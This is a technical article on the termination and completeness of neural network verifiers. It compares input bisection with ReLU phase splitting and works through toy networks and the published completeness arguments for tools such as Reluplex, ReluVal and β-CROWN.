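# Termination and completeness of neural network verifiers: input bisection, ReLU case splitting and their combination

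## What the verifier must decide, and the two ways to split the problem

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a statement about the network's output. It must either prove that the statement holds for every input in the region or produce an input for which it fails. Testing can find a failing input but cannot prove that none exists, because a region such as "any speed between 100 and 1200 feet per second" contains infinitely many inputs and a test checks finitely many. Much of the field's work uses the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged insufficient to show that a continuous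 function has no fault anywhere.

### Networks, properties and the margin

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, using fixed weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result z. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron therefore has two phases. It is active when z is positive and outputs z, and it is inactive when z is negative and outputs zero. At z = 0, both phases give zero.

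The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network. If the phase of every neuron is fixed, only sums and constant multiples remain, so the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore continuous and piecewise linear, with one piece for each combination of phases that some input produces. Networks with sigmoid-like activations have no such pieces, so arguments about phases do not apply to them.

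Here the input region is a box, with one interval for each input coordinate. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and five outputs. Each output is the score for one piece of advice, and the network gives the advice with the lowest score. The first property that Katz and colleagues checked covers a distant, slow intruder that is at least 55,947.691 feet away and moving at 60 feet per second or less, while the drone flies at 1145 feet per second or more. Throughout that box, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. For an image classifier, the usual box lets every pixel change by at most a small amount ε, and the property is that the right class keeps the highest score.

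Verifiers express such a statement as a specification function f, which computes a single number from the network's output. The property holds when f ≥ 0, or f > 0, on the whole box. For the property above, f is 1500 minus the clear-of-conflict score. If several inequalities must hold together, f is the smallest of their individual values, and if one of them is enough, f is the largest. For example, another ACAS Xu property is that clear of conflict never has the worst score of the five, so f is the highest of the other four scores minus the clear-of-conflict score. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and a minimum is a maximum with the signs flipped, a few extra ReLU layers at the end of the network can compute f. The result is a ReLU network with one output. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put every problem into this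 form, which lets one procedure handle all properties. They are clear that it makes none of the problems easier. Katz and colleagues had proved the decision problem NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

The margin is the smallest value of f on the box, which exists because f is continuous and the box is closed and bounded. Whether the property is written f ≥ 0 or f > 0, it holds if the margin is positive and fails for some input if the margin is negative. If the margin is zero, f ≥ 0 holds but f > 0 does not, because any input with f = 0 is a counterexample. A property with zero margin is called tight.

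Papers differ on whether the inequality is strict. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, wrote robustness with ≥, while the 2020 paper from the same group uses >. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, count an input as a true counterexample even when the right class only ties with another. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write that the true label must exceed every other, but their formula for a counterexample requires the true label to score strictly lower than another, so a tie passes. The theory as Katz and colleagues present it has only =, ≤ and ≥, though they note that extensions of their method handle strict inequalities. Without those extensions, it cannot express "more than 1500", the exact opposite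 of "at most 1500". The nearest query is "at least 1500", which treats a score of exactly 1500 as a violation. Two correct verifiers can therefore give opposite answers on a tight property, and anyone comparing them has to check which inequality each one uses.

A margin of exactly zero is easy to produce, on purpose or by accident. If the network's output comes from a ReLU, the property "output ≥ 0" has zero margin as soon as one input in the box leaves that neuron inactive. The margin is also zero when the threshold is set to the largest value the network attains. A binary search for the largest safe region around a data point drives the margin towards zero by design. The 500 properties of the CollisionDetection benchmark, about whether two vehicles will collide, come from such a search, and Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues observed that some of them lie extremely close to the line between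 true and false. In their tests with a deliberately varied margin, every kind of solver took significantly longer on properties with a small margin.

### Two networks small enough to check by hand

The first example network takes two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

M(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

The network computes M = max(x, y). If y ≥ x, the neuron is active and M = x + (y − x) = y; otherwise the neuron outputs zero and M = x. At (0.2, 0.7), for instance, M = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses this network as its worked example. Its drawing also passes x through a ReLU, which changes nothing because x is never negative.

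The second is

A(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x − y) − (x − y).

For x ≥ y this is 2(x − y) − (x − y) = x − y, and for x < y it is 0 − (x − y) = y − x. So A computes |x − y|, and at (0.2, 0.7) it gives 0.5.

Each network has a natural tight property on the unit square. For the claim "M is at most 1", f = 1 − M, which is zero on the right and top edges of the square. For the claim "A is at least 0", f = A, which is zero on the diagonal x = y. Changing the threshold can give any other margin. For example, f = 1.1 − M has margin 0.1, and f = 0.9 − M has margin −0.1, with (1, 0) as one counterexample.

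### One pass of bound propagation

To prove a property over a whole box, a verifier needs a guaranteed lower bound on f there. Bound propagation computes this bound layer by layer, using linear bounds in place of each ReLU neuron whose phase is not yet fixed.

Consider the claim that M is at most 1 on the unit square. A lower bound on f = 1 − M is equivalent to an upper bound on M. The neuron's input z = y − x ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, so the neuron is unstable, meaning that its computed bounds allow both phases. Plain interval arithmetic carries forward only the ranges, x in [0, 1] and ReLU(z) in [0, 1], and so gives M an upper bound of 2, a value that would require x = 1 in the first term and x = 0 in the second. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem and gives a smaller example,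 in which interval arithmetic bounds 2x − x by [−1, 2] for x in [0, 1].

The remedy is to carry formulas in x and y instead of bare ranges. An unstable neuron bends, so no single formula fits it exactly, but a straight line can bound it from above. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u) stays on or above the ReLU:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1 this is (z + 1)/2, that is, (y − x + 1)/2. Adding x gives

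M ≤ x + (y − x + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 1.5. Hjort and Rezine obtain the same figure. The true maximum is 1. The whole error of 0.5 comes from the straight line: at (1, 1) the neuron's input is 0, its true output is 0, and the line gives 1/2 there.

Better arithmetic does not remove this error. A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and a solver can do this exactly in finitely many steps. The LP with the same constraints, including this upper line, also returns 1.5 (own arithmetic). The pass still proves "M is at most 1.6". For "M is at most 1" it yields only f ≥ −0.5, which neither proves the property nor gives an input that violates it.

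Any line kz with k between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z). Hjort and Rezine use k = u/(u − l), which equals 1/2 only when the interval [l, u] for z is symmetric about zero, as it is for A on the unit square. With z = x − y, the network is 2·ReLU(z) − z. Setting k = 1/2 gives A ≥ z − z = 0, which proves f ≥ 0 in one pass, while k = 0 and k = 1 give only A ≥ −1 (own arithmetic). A lower bound of 0 does not prove f > 0.

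### Branch and bound

If one pass doesn't settle the question, the verifier usually splits the problem into smaller ones, on which the lines fit more closely. This search is called branch and bound. For a property of the form f ≥ 0, it runs as follows.

1. Put the whole box on a list of open subproblems.
2. If the list is empty, report that the property holds and stop. Otherwise take one subproblem off the list.
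3. Compute a lower limit on f over it. If the limit is at least 0, close the subproblem and go back to step 2.
4. Evaluate the network at one or more inputs inside the subproblem. If f is negative at one of them, report that input as a counterexample and stop.
5. Split the subproblem into two that together cover it, put both on the list, and go back to step 2.

When the property is f > 0, step 3 needs a lower bound strictly above 0, and step 4 accepts any input with f ≤ 0 as a counterexample. The subproblems form a tree whose leaves are the subproblems that the search never splits.

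Bunel, Lu and colleagues describe a slightly more general search that computes the margin. It tracks the best upper limit found so far (the smallest f at any input tried) and the lowest lower limit over the open subproblems, and stops when the two differ by less than a small ε. To decide a property, the search starts with the upper limit at 0 instead of infinity. Their pseudocode keeps a subproblem only if its lower limit is strictly less than the upper limit, so it then discards a subproblem whose lower limit is exactly 0. This is correct for f ≥ 0, but the paper requires f > 0, so the discarded subproblem may contain a counterexample.

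The framework leaves open which subproblem to take next, how to compute the limits, and how to split. Termination depends mostly on the last two. Verifiers have mainly used two kinds of split.

Bisection cuts the box in half along one input coordinate. A simple rule picks the longest side. Wang and colleagues pick the side with the most influence on the output, measured by its width times a bound on the gradient. Both halves are boxes, so the same bound propagation runs on them unchanged. Cutting the unit square at x = 1/2 and repeating the pass on M lowers the upper limit from 1.5 to 7/6 on the left half and to 4/3 on the right (own arithmetic). Both limits are still above 1, and y − x can still take either sign in each half.

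ReLU splitting fixes an unstable neuron to each of its phases in turn. For M, one subproblem adds the constraint y ≥ x, under which the network outputs y, and the other adds y ≤ x, under which it outputs x. Both outputs are at most 1 on the square, so a single split proves f ≥ 0, and evaluating the network at (1, 0) refutes f > 0. However, the subproblems are no longer boxes. Here they are triangles, and in general each fixed phase adds an inequality, so bounding f exactly requires an LP. Bunel, Lu and colleagues point out that the added inequalities can also contradict one another and leave a subproblem with no inputs, which never happens with bisection.

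The two methods also differ in how many splits they have to choose from. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, while the digit classifier that Wang and colleagues tested has 784 inputs. The same group reported in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) that input bisection becomes drastically less efficient as the number of input dimensions grows. Their next tool, Neurify, splits neurons instead. The methods also differ in whether splitting must end. A network has finitely many neurons, and each neuron's phase needs to be fixed only once along any branch, so the tree of phases is finite, whereas an interval can always be halved again.

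Both ideas were in use before anyone described them together. Reluplex, in 2017, extended the simplex method for linear programs with rules for repairing violated ReLU constraints, and split a neuron into its phases only when it had needed too many repairs. Planet, a solver by Rüdiger Ehlers from the same year, searched directly for a consistent assignment of phases. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues then showed that both solvers are instances of branch and bound, and proposed halving the input as an alternative that neither used. Their best bisecting method solved 98.40% of the ACAS Xu properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.26% in two hours. They attributed most of that gain to tighter bounds and a better choice of where to split, and little to splitting inputs instead of phases. In 2018, ReluVal, a tool by Wang and colleagues, introduced bisection with symbolic bounds, and a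 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues described ReluVal and Neurify as branch and bound too.

### Sound, complete, terminating

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. In branch and bound, this requires every computed lower bound to be valid and the two parts of every split to cover the whole subproblem. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

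A verifier terminates if its search always ends, whatever the network and the property. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always ends with a proof or a true counterexample. Some authors don't include termination in their definition of completeness. Katz and colleagues call a calculus (a set of rules for deriving answers) complete if some sequence of its rules leads to the right answer from any starting point. They address separately whether a solver finds that sequence, using a strategy that forces a split after a fixed number of repairs. Bunel and colleagues, in 2020, call algorithms complete if "they are able to report all correct properties". Read literally, this includes a method that proves every true property but runs forever on some false ones. They list ReluVal among the complete methods, but Hjort and Rezine write that tools which halve one input dimension at a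 time have difficulty terminating on networks like M.

δ-completeness is a weaker guarantee. A δ-complete verifier always terminates, either with a proof or with an input at which f is at most δ, a small positive number chosen in advance. Anderson and colleagues, whose tool Charon is sound and δ-complete, describe such an input as within δ of being a true counterexample. Suppose the claim is "M is at most 1.005", so that the margin is 0.005, and δ is 0.01. The claim is true, but a δ-complete verifier may still return (1, 0), where f = 0.005. If the verifier is sound, its proofs are as valid as any other verifier's, but users must check the sign of f at any input it returns to know whether that input is a true counterexample.

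All of these definitions allow unlimited time, but in practice verifiers run with a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues stopped theirs after 1200 seconds per input, and Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues stopped theirs after two hours per property. As Tjeng and colleagues note, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, settling some queries and leaving the rest undecided, though a longer limit lets it settle more. Reluplex is complete, but it timed out on 4 of the 45 networks for the ACAS Xu property about distant, slow intruders. Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal proved within 4 hours a property that Reluplex had not settled in more than 5 days. ReluVal in turn outputs "timeout" once its iterations reach a preset threshold, whether a few more cuts would have finished the proof or no number of cuts would.

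## Splitting on ReLU phases: why the tree is finite and what each leaf needs

### Why the splits run out

The number of unstable neurons limits the size of the tree of phases. Suppose that bound propagation on the whole input box leaves N neurons unstable. Once the search splits a neuron, its phase stays fixed in every subproblem further down the branch, because each covers a subset of the same inputs. The search therefore never has to split that neuron again, and after at most N splits a branch has no unstable neurons left. The tree is binary with depth at most N, so it has at most 2^N leaves and 2^(N+1) − 1 nodes in all. Each node requires one bound computation, so the splitting stops after finitely many computations.

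This argument does not depend on the margin. The tree is finite whether the property is f ≥ 0 or f > 0, whether it is true, false or tight, and in whatever order the search splits the neurons.

Each split shrinks the input set, but the computed bounds on a neuron can still widen because bound propagation picks new linear relaxations each time. A neuron that was stable at the root may then look unstable deeper in the tree. Keeping the tighter of the old and new bounds prevents this. Without that step, the tree is still finite, but its depth limit is the total number of ReLU neurons instead of N.

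Together, the two halves of a split must also cover every input. Papers usually write them as z ≥ 0 and z < 0, where z is the neuron's input. An LP can't include strict inequalities, so in practice the second half becomes z ≤ 0 and the halves overlap at z = 0. The overlap is harmless because both phases output 0 there, as the network does.

### Counting pieces instead of patterns

The limit 2^N counts every combination of phases, including those that no input produces. For example, if one neuron receives x and another receives x − 1, the second can't be active while the first is inactive. A search that closes such empty branches immediately has a much smaller tree.

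Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) worked out how much smaller in *LipBaB*. Their program computes the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, which is the largest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. It uses branch and bound over phases, so its tree has the same shape as a verifier's, although it bounds a different quantity. At each subproblem, the program picks an undecided neuron in the first layer that has one. All neurons in earlier layers have known phases, so this neuron's input z is a linear function of the network's inputs, and the condition z = 0 cuts the region along a flat surface. An LP then tests whether each side of the cut contains any input. The program splits only if both sides do. If only one does, it gives the neuron that side's phase and moves on to the next neuron.

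Every split therefore has two non-empty children, and every leaf is a different linear piece of the network. With p pieces, the tree has at most p leaves. Because every split has two children, there is one fewer split than there are leaves, so the tree has at most 2p − 1 nodes. The emptiness tests need at most 2Np LPs in total, because each branch tests a neuron at most once, with two LPs (own arithmetic). Bhowmick and colleagues use strict inequalities on both sides of a cut. LPs use non-strict inequalities, and with those p must also count phase patterns that occur only on the border between two pieces.

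The ACAS Xu networks show how far apart the two counts are. Their 300 ReLU neurons, in six layers of 50, allow 2^300 phase patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. The number of pieces is smaller because the networks have only 5 inputs. The 50 neurons of the first layer cut the input space along 50 flat surfaces. When a new surface joins those already there, it adds one region for each part into which the old ones cut it. Counting in this way gives the standard formula for the largest possible number of regions, which for 50 surfaces in 5 dimensions is

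1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

Those 50 neurons alone have 2^50 phase patterns, about 1.1 × 10^15, so at least 99.9999997% of the patterns are empty (own arithmetic).

Within each piece, the neurons of the second layer are again linear functions of the 5 inputs, so they cut the piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. Over six layers, p is therefore at most 2,369,936^6, or about 1.8 × 10^38 (own arithmetic). That is 52 orders of magnitude below 2^300 but still far too many pieces to visit.

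Neither figure predicts running time, because a search closes most branches long before it has split every neuron. The largest network that Bhowmick and colleagues tested had 90 ReLU neurons and 10 inputs. Their program found its exact Lipschitz constant on a small input box in 56 to 79 seconds, depending on the norm, although the neurons have about 10^27 phase patterns.

### What a leaf needs

Because the tree is finite, splitting always stops. The verifier may still not reach an answer, because it must also settle every leaf, and a leaf has no ReLUs left to split. The two example networks behave very differently in this respect.

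The claim "M is at most 1" has zero margin, but a single split proves it, so the search ends with three nodes. For the looser claim "M is at most 1 + m", the same three nodes suffice when m is between 0 and 0.5, and the root alone suffices when m is at least 0.5 (own arithmetic).

For "A is at least 0", f is z = x − y in the active leaf and y − x in the inactive leaf. If the verifier replaces the ReLU with the linear function for each phase but drops the phase's inequality, it minimises x − y over the whole square and gets −1 at (0, 1). In the other leaf it gets −1 at (1, 0). Neither input satisfies its leaf's inequality. The network is now linear in both leaves and no unstable neuron remains to split, but the property is still undecided.

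An LP that keeps the inequality x ≥ y minimises x − y over the triangle below the diagonal and returns 0, the correct minimum. It returns 0 in the other leaf too.

| Leaf | f on the leaf | Minimum over the whole square | Minimum over the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| M ≤ 1, active (y ≥ x) | 1 − y | 0 | 0 |
| M ≤ 1, inactive (y ≤ x) | 1 − x | 0 | 0 |
| A ≥ 0, active (x ≥ y) | x − y | −1 | 0 |
| A ≥ 0, inactive (x ≤ y) | y − x | −1 | 0 |

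The difference comes from the shape of f. When f is 1 − M, it is the smaller of 1 − x and 1 − y, so each formula lies on or above f everywhere, and minimising one over too large a region can't give less than the true minimum. When f is A, it is the larger of x − y and y − x, so each formula is less than f outside its own triangle, and the same mistake can give too low a value. Most networks mix both shapes, so a verifier can't rely on the favourable one.

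### The results of Xu and colleagues

Bound propagation that drops phase constraints is attractive in practice because it is fast. An LP solver handles one subproblem at a time and is hard to run on a GPU, whereas bound propagation resembles an ordinary pass through the network and can process hundreds of subproblems at once. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a verifier this way and asked whether it was still complete, which they say earlier work had usually taken for granted.

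Their Theorem 3.1 shows that branch and bound over phases is incomplete when it uses only bound propagation. The counterexample has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons that both receive x. The output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, so f ≥ 0 holds with zero margin. Splitting both neurons gives four leaves. Where both are active, the output is x − x = 0, and where both are inactive it is 0 − 0 = 0. The other two leaves require x to be negative for one neuron and non-negative for the other. No input satisfies both conditions, but bound propagation doesn't detect the contradiction. It minimizes 0 − x in one leaf and x − 0 in the other over the whole interval from −1 to 1, and returns −1 for each. The overall lower bound is therefore −1, which is too low to prove the property.

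The order of the splits matters in this example. If the search splits only the neuron with the minus sign and tunes the slope of the line under the other, it gets a bound of 0 in both halves and finishes (own arithmetic). But a guarantee has to hold for every order the splitting rule might produce.

In Theorem 3.2, Xu and colleagues claim that the search is complete if an LP detects every empty leaf. In the proof they list the 2^N leaves, remove the empty ones, and argue that bound propagation is exact on the rest because the network is linear there. The last step fails on A. Both leaves of A contain inputs and the network is linear on each, but bound propagation returns −1 because it minimises over the whole square rather than over each leaf.

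If a verifier of this kind tunes its slopes, it can prove A ≥ 0 at the root with slope 1/2. But tuning is not enough if the same function is written with two copies of the neuron, as 3·ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) − z. No choice of slope then gives a root bound above −0.5. If the search splits the copy with weight 3 first, it ends with two non-empty leaves whose bounds are both −1 (own arithmetic), and testing leaves for emptiness does not discard them.

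A similar problem arises in the counterexample to Theorem 3.1. An LP can express "x negative" only as x ≤ 0. Together with x ≥ 0, this leaves the single input x = 0, so the LP is feasible even though the leaf is contradictory. A verifier that uses the LP only to check feasibility keeps the leaf and its bound of −1. If it also minimises f over the LP's feasible set, it gets 0 and the leaf closes.

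So the LP must bound every leaf that bound propagation does not settle, whether or not the leaf is empty. The program that Xu and colleagues describe does this. Its LP step computes bounds under the phase constraints, and the program drops a subproblem if the LP proves the property or has no feasible input. The program supports a completeness claim better than their theorem does as stated.

### Solving a leaf exactly

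Once a leaf has a phase for every neuron, the verifier can build the LP by going through the layers in order and writing each neuron's input z as a linear function of the network's inputs. An active neuron passes that function on and adds the constraint z ≥ 0, while an inactive neuron passes on zero and adds z ≤ 0. The output f is then also a linear function of the network's inputs, and the LP minimises it over the box subject to these constraints. For an ACAS Xu network, the LP has 5 variables, at most 300 phase constraints and 10 input bounds.

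The LP result settles the leaf in every case. If the LP is infeasible, the leaf is empty. If the minimum of f is positive, the property holds on the leaf. If it is negative, the LP also returns an input that attains it, which is a true counterexample. If the minimum is exactly 0, the property holds on the leaf when it requires f ≥ 0, and the returned input refutes it when it requires f > 0. A counterexample on the border of the leaf is still valid, because the network's output there is the same in either phase. This assumes exact arithmetic, which most LP solvers don't use.

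Since the tree is finite, this proves that ReLU splitting is complete. The search performs at most 2^(N+1) − 1 bound computations, then solves at most 2^N LPs, each of which ends in finitely many steps with a definite answer.

### When to call the LP

Xu and colleagues want to make as few LP calls as possible, since each one gives up the speed of the graphics card. In the text, they call the LP when further splits no longer improve the bounds or when all unstable neurons have been split. Their printed algorithm instead calls it when the list of open subproblems reaches a threshold, which they set to 12,000 because of the card's memory. If the LP closes a subproblem, the program tries the LP on the parent as well, and if that succeeds, it removes everything below the parent.

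The threshold is not enough for completeness on small problems. They argue that it is, since the list gets that long only when the tree is deep. But a network with 13 unstable neurons has at most 2^13 = 8,192 leaves, so its list can never reach 12,000 (own arithmetic). On A the list holds two leaves, and the printed loop then has no neuron to split and no instruction to call the LP. An implementation needs the rule from the text, which sends a leaf with no unstable neurons to the LP regardless of the list's length.

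The experiments show why the weaker bounds are still useful. The test networks classify small colour images and have between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLU neurons. On the hardest group of properties for the smallest network, a search by Bunel and colleagues that solved an LP at every node explored 1,843 branches on average and timed out on 35.2% of the properties after an hour. The program of Xu and colleagues, which used a parallel version of the same splitting rule, explored 96,755 branches on average and timed out on 13.0%. Bounding many subproblems loosely therefore decided more properties than bounding a few tightly. Some properties still timed out because completeness doesn't guarantee an answer within a time limit.

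### Phase constraints as multipliers

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) then put the phase constraints into bound propagation itself. It gives each split neuron a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0 that penalizes violations of the neuron's phase constraint.

For example, in the active leaf of A, f is z = x − y and the constraint is z ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the function z − βz is at most z wherever the constraint holds, so its minimum over the whole square is a valid lower bound on f over the leaf. Since z ranges from −1 to 1 on the square, that minimum is −|1 − β|. Setting β = 0 gives −1, the bound without the constraint; β = 0.8 gives −0.2 (own arithmetic); and β = 1 gives 0, the LP bound.

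The same approach works layer by layer in a deep network. Bound propagation works backwards from the output and keeps a coefficient for each neuron's input. The method subtracts β from that coefficient if the neuron is fixed as active and adds β if it is fixed as inactive. This takes about as much computation as ordinary bound propagation. Any non-negative values of β give a sound bound, so the verifier can improve them by gradient ascent and stop at any point. Wang and colleagues prove that the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the LP's value, as long as both methods use the same bounds on the hidden neurons. Their method can also tune those bounds, which a single LP can't do, so at inner nodes it sometimes gives a tighter bound than the LP.

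On 100 properties of the smallest image network, the new method timed out on 6, while the program by Xu and colleagues timed out on 17 with the same splitting rule. Part of that gain may come from hardware, because the older figures are those Xu and colleagues reported from an older graphics card.

### Does β-CROWN's completeness claim hold?

Theorem 3.3 of the β-CROWN paper states that the method is sound and complete when it splits ReLU neurons. It is sound because any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. To prove completeness, Wang and colleagues consider a leaf in which every neuron has a fixed phase. No slopes remain to choose, and the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so gradient ascent converges to its maximum, which equals the LP's minimum.

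A sequence of bounds can converge to the exact minimum m of f on such a leaf without ever reaching it. If m is positive, the bounds still exceed 0 after finitely many steps, and the leaf closes. If m is 0, every bound may lie below 0, and then the verifier never proves f ≥ 0. In the active leaf of A the bound is −|1 − β|, so the ascent proves the property only if it reaches β = 1 exactly. With steps of 0.3, for instance, β can alternate between 0.9 and 1.2 forever, and the bound never gets above −0.1 (own arithmetic).

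With the settings that Wang and colleagues report, the ascent doesn't come that close. They take 20 steps, the first of size 0.05 and each later one 2% smaller. Starting from 0, β reaches about 0.83, which gives a bound of −0.17. More steps help only up to a point, because steps that shrink at this rate add up to at most 2.5. If f is 10·A instead of A, the best β is 10, but β can't exceed 2.5, so the bound never rises above −7.5 (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues chose these settings to get quick bounds at inner nodes. For the theorem they propose a line search, which tries out step lengths instead of following a fixed schedule. With a single multiplier, an exact line search reaches β = 1. With several, the bound has kinks, and at a kink the computed direction may not increase the bound, so the proof would need more than a line search.

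If m is negative, the bound correctly stays below 0, and the verifier needs a counterexample. To look for one, the method evaluates the network at the input that minimises the current linear bound over the box. This can fail, as with the false claim "A is at least 0.1", where f = A − 0.1. In the active leaf, the minimising input is the corner (0, 1) while β is below 1 and the corner (1, 0) once it is above 1. At both corners A = 1 and f = 0.9. Every counterexample lies in a band around the diagonal, and the method never evaluates an input there unless β is exactly 1 (own arithmetic). The upper and lower limits therefore differ in this example even though every neuron has a phase, contrary to an argument in a footnote by Wang and colleagues. Averaging the two corners gives the counterexample (0.5, 0.5), and an LP would return an input on the diagonal. Many verifiers also run an ordinary attack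 on the network first, which would probably find this counterexample, but attacks aren't guaranteed to find every one.

Empty leaves raise the same difficulty. In the counterexample of Xu and colleagues, f is −x, and one leaf is contradictory because one neuron requires x < 0 while the other requires x ≥ 0. In theory, the bound on an empty leaf grows without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier soon drops the leaf. Here, with multipliers β₁ and β₂, the bound is −|β₁ − β₂ − 1| (own arithmetic), which never exceeds 0 because the two halves touch at x = 0. The ascent must again reach this maximum exactly.

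The printed algorithm is weaker than the theorem in two more ways. First, its loop also stops when the upper and lower limits are close enough or the list of subproblems is full, possibly without a proof or a counterexample. Second, it accepts a lower limit of 0 as proof, although the paper writes the property as f > 0. On A with β = 1, it would therefore report f > 0 as proved, even though f = 0 on the whole diagonal.

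Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) use the same argument in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. Their method adds constraints that tie several neurons together, which cuts the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude on their test networks. To show completeness, they consider the case in which every neuron's phase is fixed and assume optimal β, citing the β-CROWN paper. They correctly require a lower bound strictly above 0 to prove f > 0, but they report a counterexample only if f is strictly below 0 at some input. If the minimum of f is exactly 0, both tests fail, even with optimal β.

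Wang and colleagues note that in most real runs the verifier finishes or times out before it has split every unstable neuron, so it rarely reaches a fully split leaf. The gap appears on small networks and on properties with a margin at or very near zero. The verifier can close it by sending each fully split leaf that is still open after a fixed number of steps to an LP. This adds little compute because most searches will never make the call, and the proof from the previous pages then applies without any assumption about convergence.

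### Learned split orders and learned conflicts

Lu and Kumar's search, one of those that Xu and colleagues use for comparison, uses a trained graph neural network to choose which neuron to split next. On the same hard group of properties, it needed 931 branches on average, against 1,843 for a hand-written rule with the same LP bounds, and timeouts fell from 35.2% to 15.6%. Poor choices by the network can make the tree larger, but they can't break the guarantee, because the network chooses only among neurons that have no phase yet and each split fixes the phase of one of them.

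If the search splits neurons in an arbitrary order, the tree can exceed 2p − 1 nodes. That limit relies on splitting the earliest undecided layer first, which makes each phase constraint linear in the inputs. If the search fixes a neuron in the fifth layer while the second still has unstable neurons, the constraint is no longer linear in the inputs. The LP must then use linear bounds for the unstable ReLUs, so it may fail to detect that a branch is empty, and the search can keep splitting that branch until every neuron has a phase. The tree still has at most 2^N leaves.

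Learning from closed branches, as SAT solvers do, needs more care. Suppose the search proves the property on a leaf with 40 fixed phases, but the proof uses only 3 of them. Every other branch that contains those 3 phases is then closed too, and the search can skip it. Skipping branches keeps the search complete because it only removes work, but soundness depends on choosing phases that are enough for the proof on their own.

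Even when a phase's β is 0, the verifier can drop it from the learned set only if the bound still holds after putting that neuron's relaxation back. For example, take f = y − ReLU(x − y) on the unit square. In the inactive leaf f = y, which is at least 0 on the whole square, so the proof succeeds with β = 0. The proof doesn't use the inequality x ≤ y, but it does use the fact that the ReLU outputs zero. Dropping the phase would imply that f ≥ 0 everywhere on the square, but f = −1 at (1, 0) (own arithmetic).

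## Bisecting the input: when the search must end and when it may not

The counting argument for phases does not apply to bisection, because a box can always be cut again. If bisection ends, it is because the bounds on f get closer to the true values as the boxes shrink, until every box is either verified or gives a counterexample. The ReluVal paper shows how fast the bounds improve. Whether they improve enough depends mainly on the margin.

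### How the error shrinks with the box

Wang and colleagues prove their result for plain interval arithmetic and state that the proof also covers ReluVal's tighter symbolic bounds. The proof relies on two properties of the computed output interval. If one box lies inside another, its output interval lies inside the other's. The output interval is also at most L times as wide as the box, where L is a constant for the network and the width of a box is the length of its longest side.

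The constant builds up layer by layer. A weighted sum multiplies the width by at most the sum of the absolute weights, and a ReLU never widens an interval. (The printed proof of the ReLU step uses an inequality that is false for wholly negative intervals such as [−2, −1], but the conclusion holds because a ReLU turns such an interval into the single value 0.) On a box of width w, M adds x, which has width w, to ReLU(y − x), which has width at most 2w, so L = 3 (own arithmetic). The function max(x, y) never changes by more than the larger of the changes in x and y, which alone would give a constant of 1. The rest comes from the dependency problem, so L depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes.

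Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, give a formula for such a constant. For a ReLU network, the constant is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, where the norm of a matrix must be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For M this gives 2 × 2 = 4, slightly worse than the 3 found by hand. The formula fails with the more common spectral norm: for a single neuron that computes x + y, it gives a bound of √2·w, but the interval is 2w wide (own arithmetic).

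Now cut every side of the input box into N equal parts. With d inputs, this makes N^d small boxes of width w/N. Take the small box whose interval has the lowest lower end. That interval contains a value that f really takes, and its width is at most L·w/N, so its lower end is at most L·w/N below the true minimum of f. The same holds at the top. Together, the computed range exceeds the true range by at most

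2L·w/N,

which is the bound in the ReluVal paper. For M on the unit square it is 6/N, so N = 60 brings the excess down to 0.1 or less (own arithmetic). The paper prints the union over N boxes only, those along the diagonal of the grid, which for N = 2 would leave out half of the unit square. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give the underlying theorem, from a textbook by Moore and colleagues, with the union over all N^d boxes.

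Linear bound propagation also converges. Boetius and colleagues prove this for CROWN, a widely used method of this kind. CROWN lacks the first of ReluVal's two properties, because a smaller box can get a worse bound than the box it came from. They therefore show that CROWN's bounds always lie within those of a looser interval method that has both properties.

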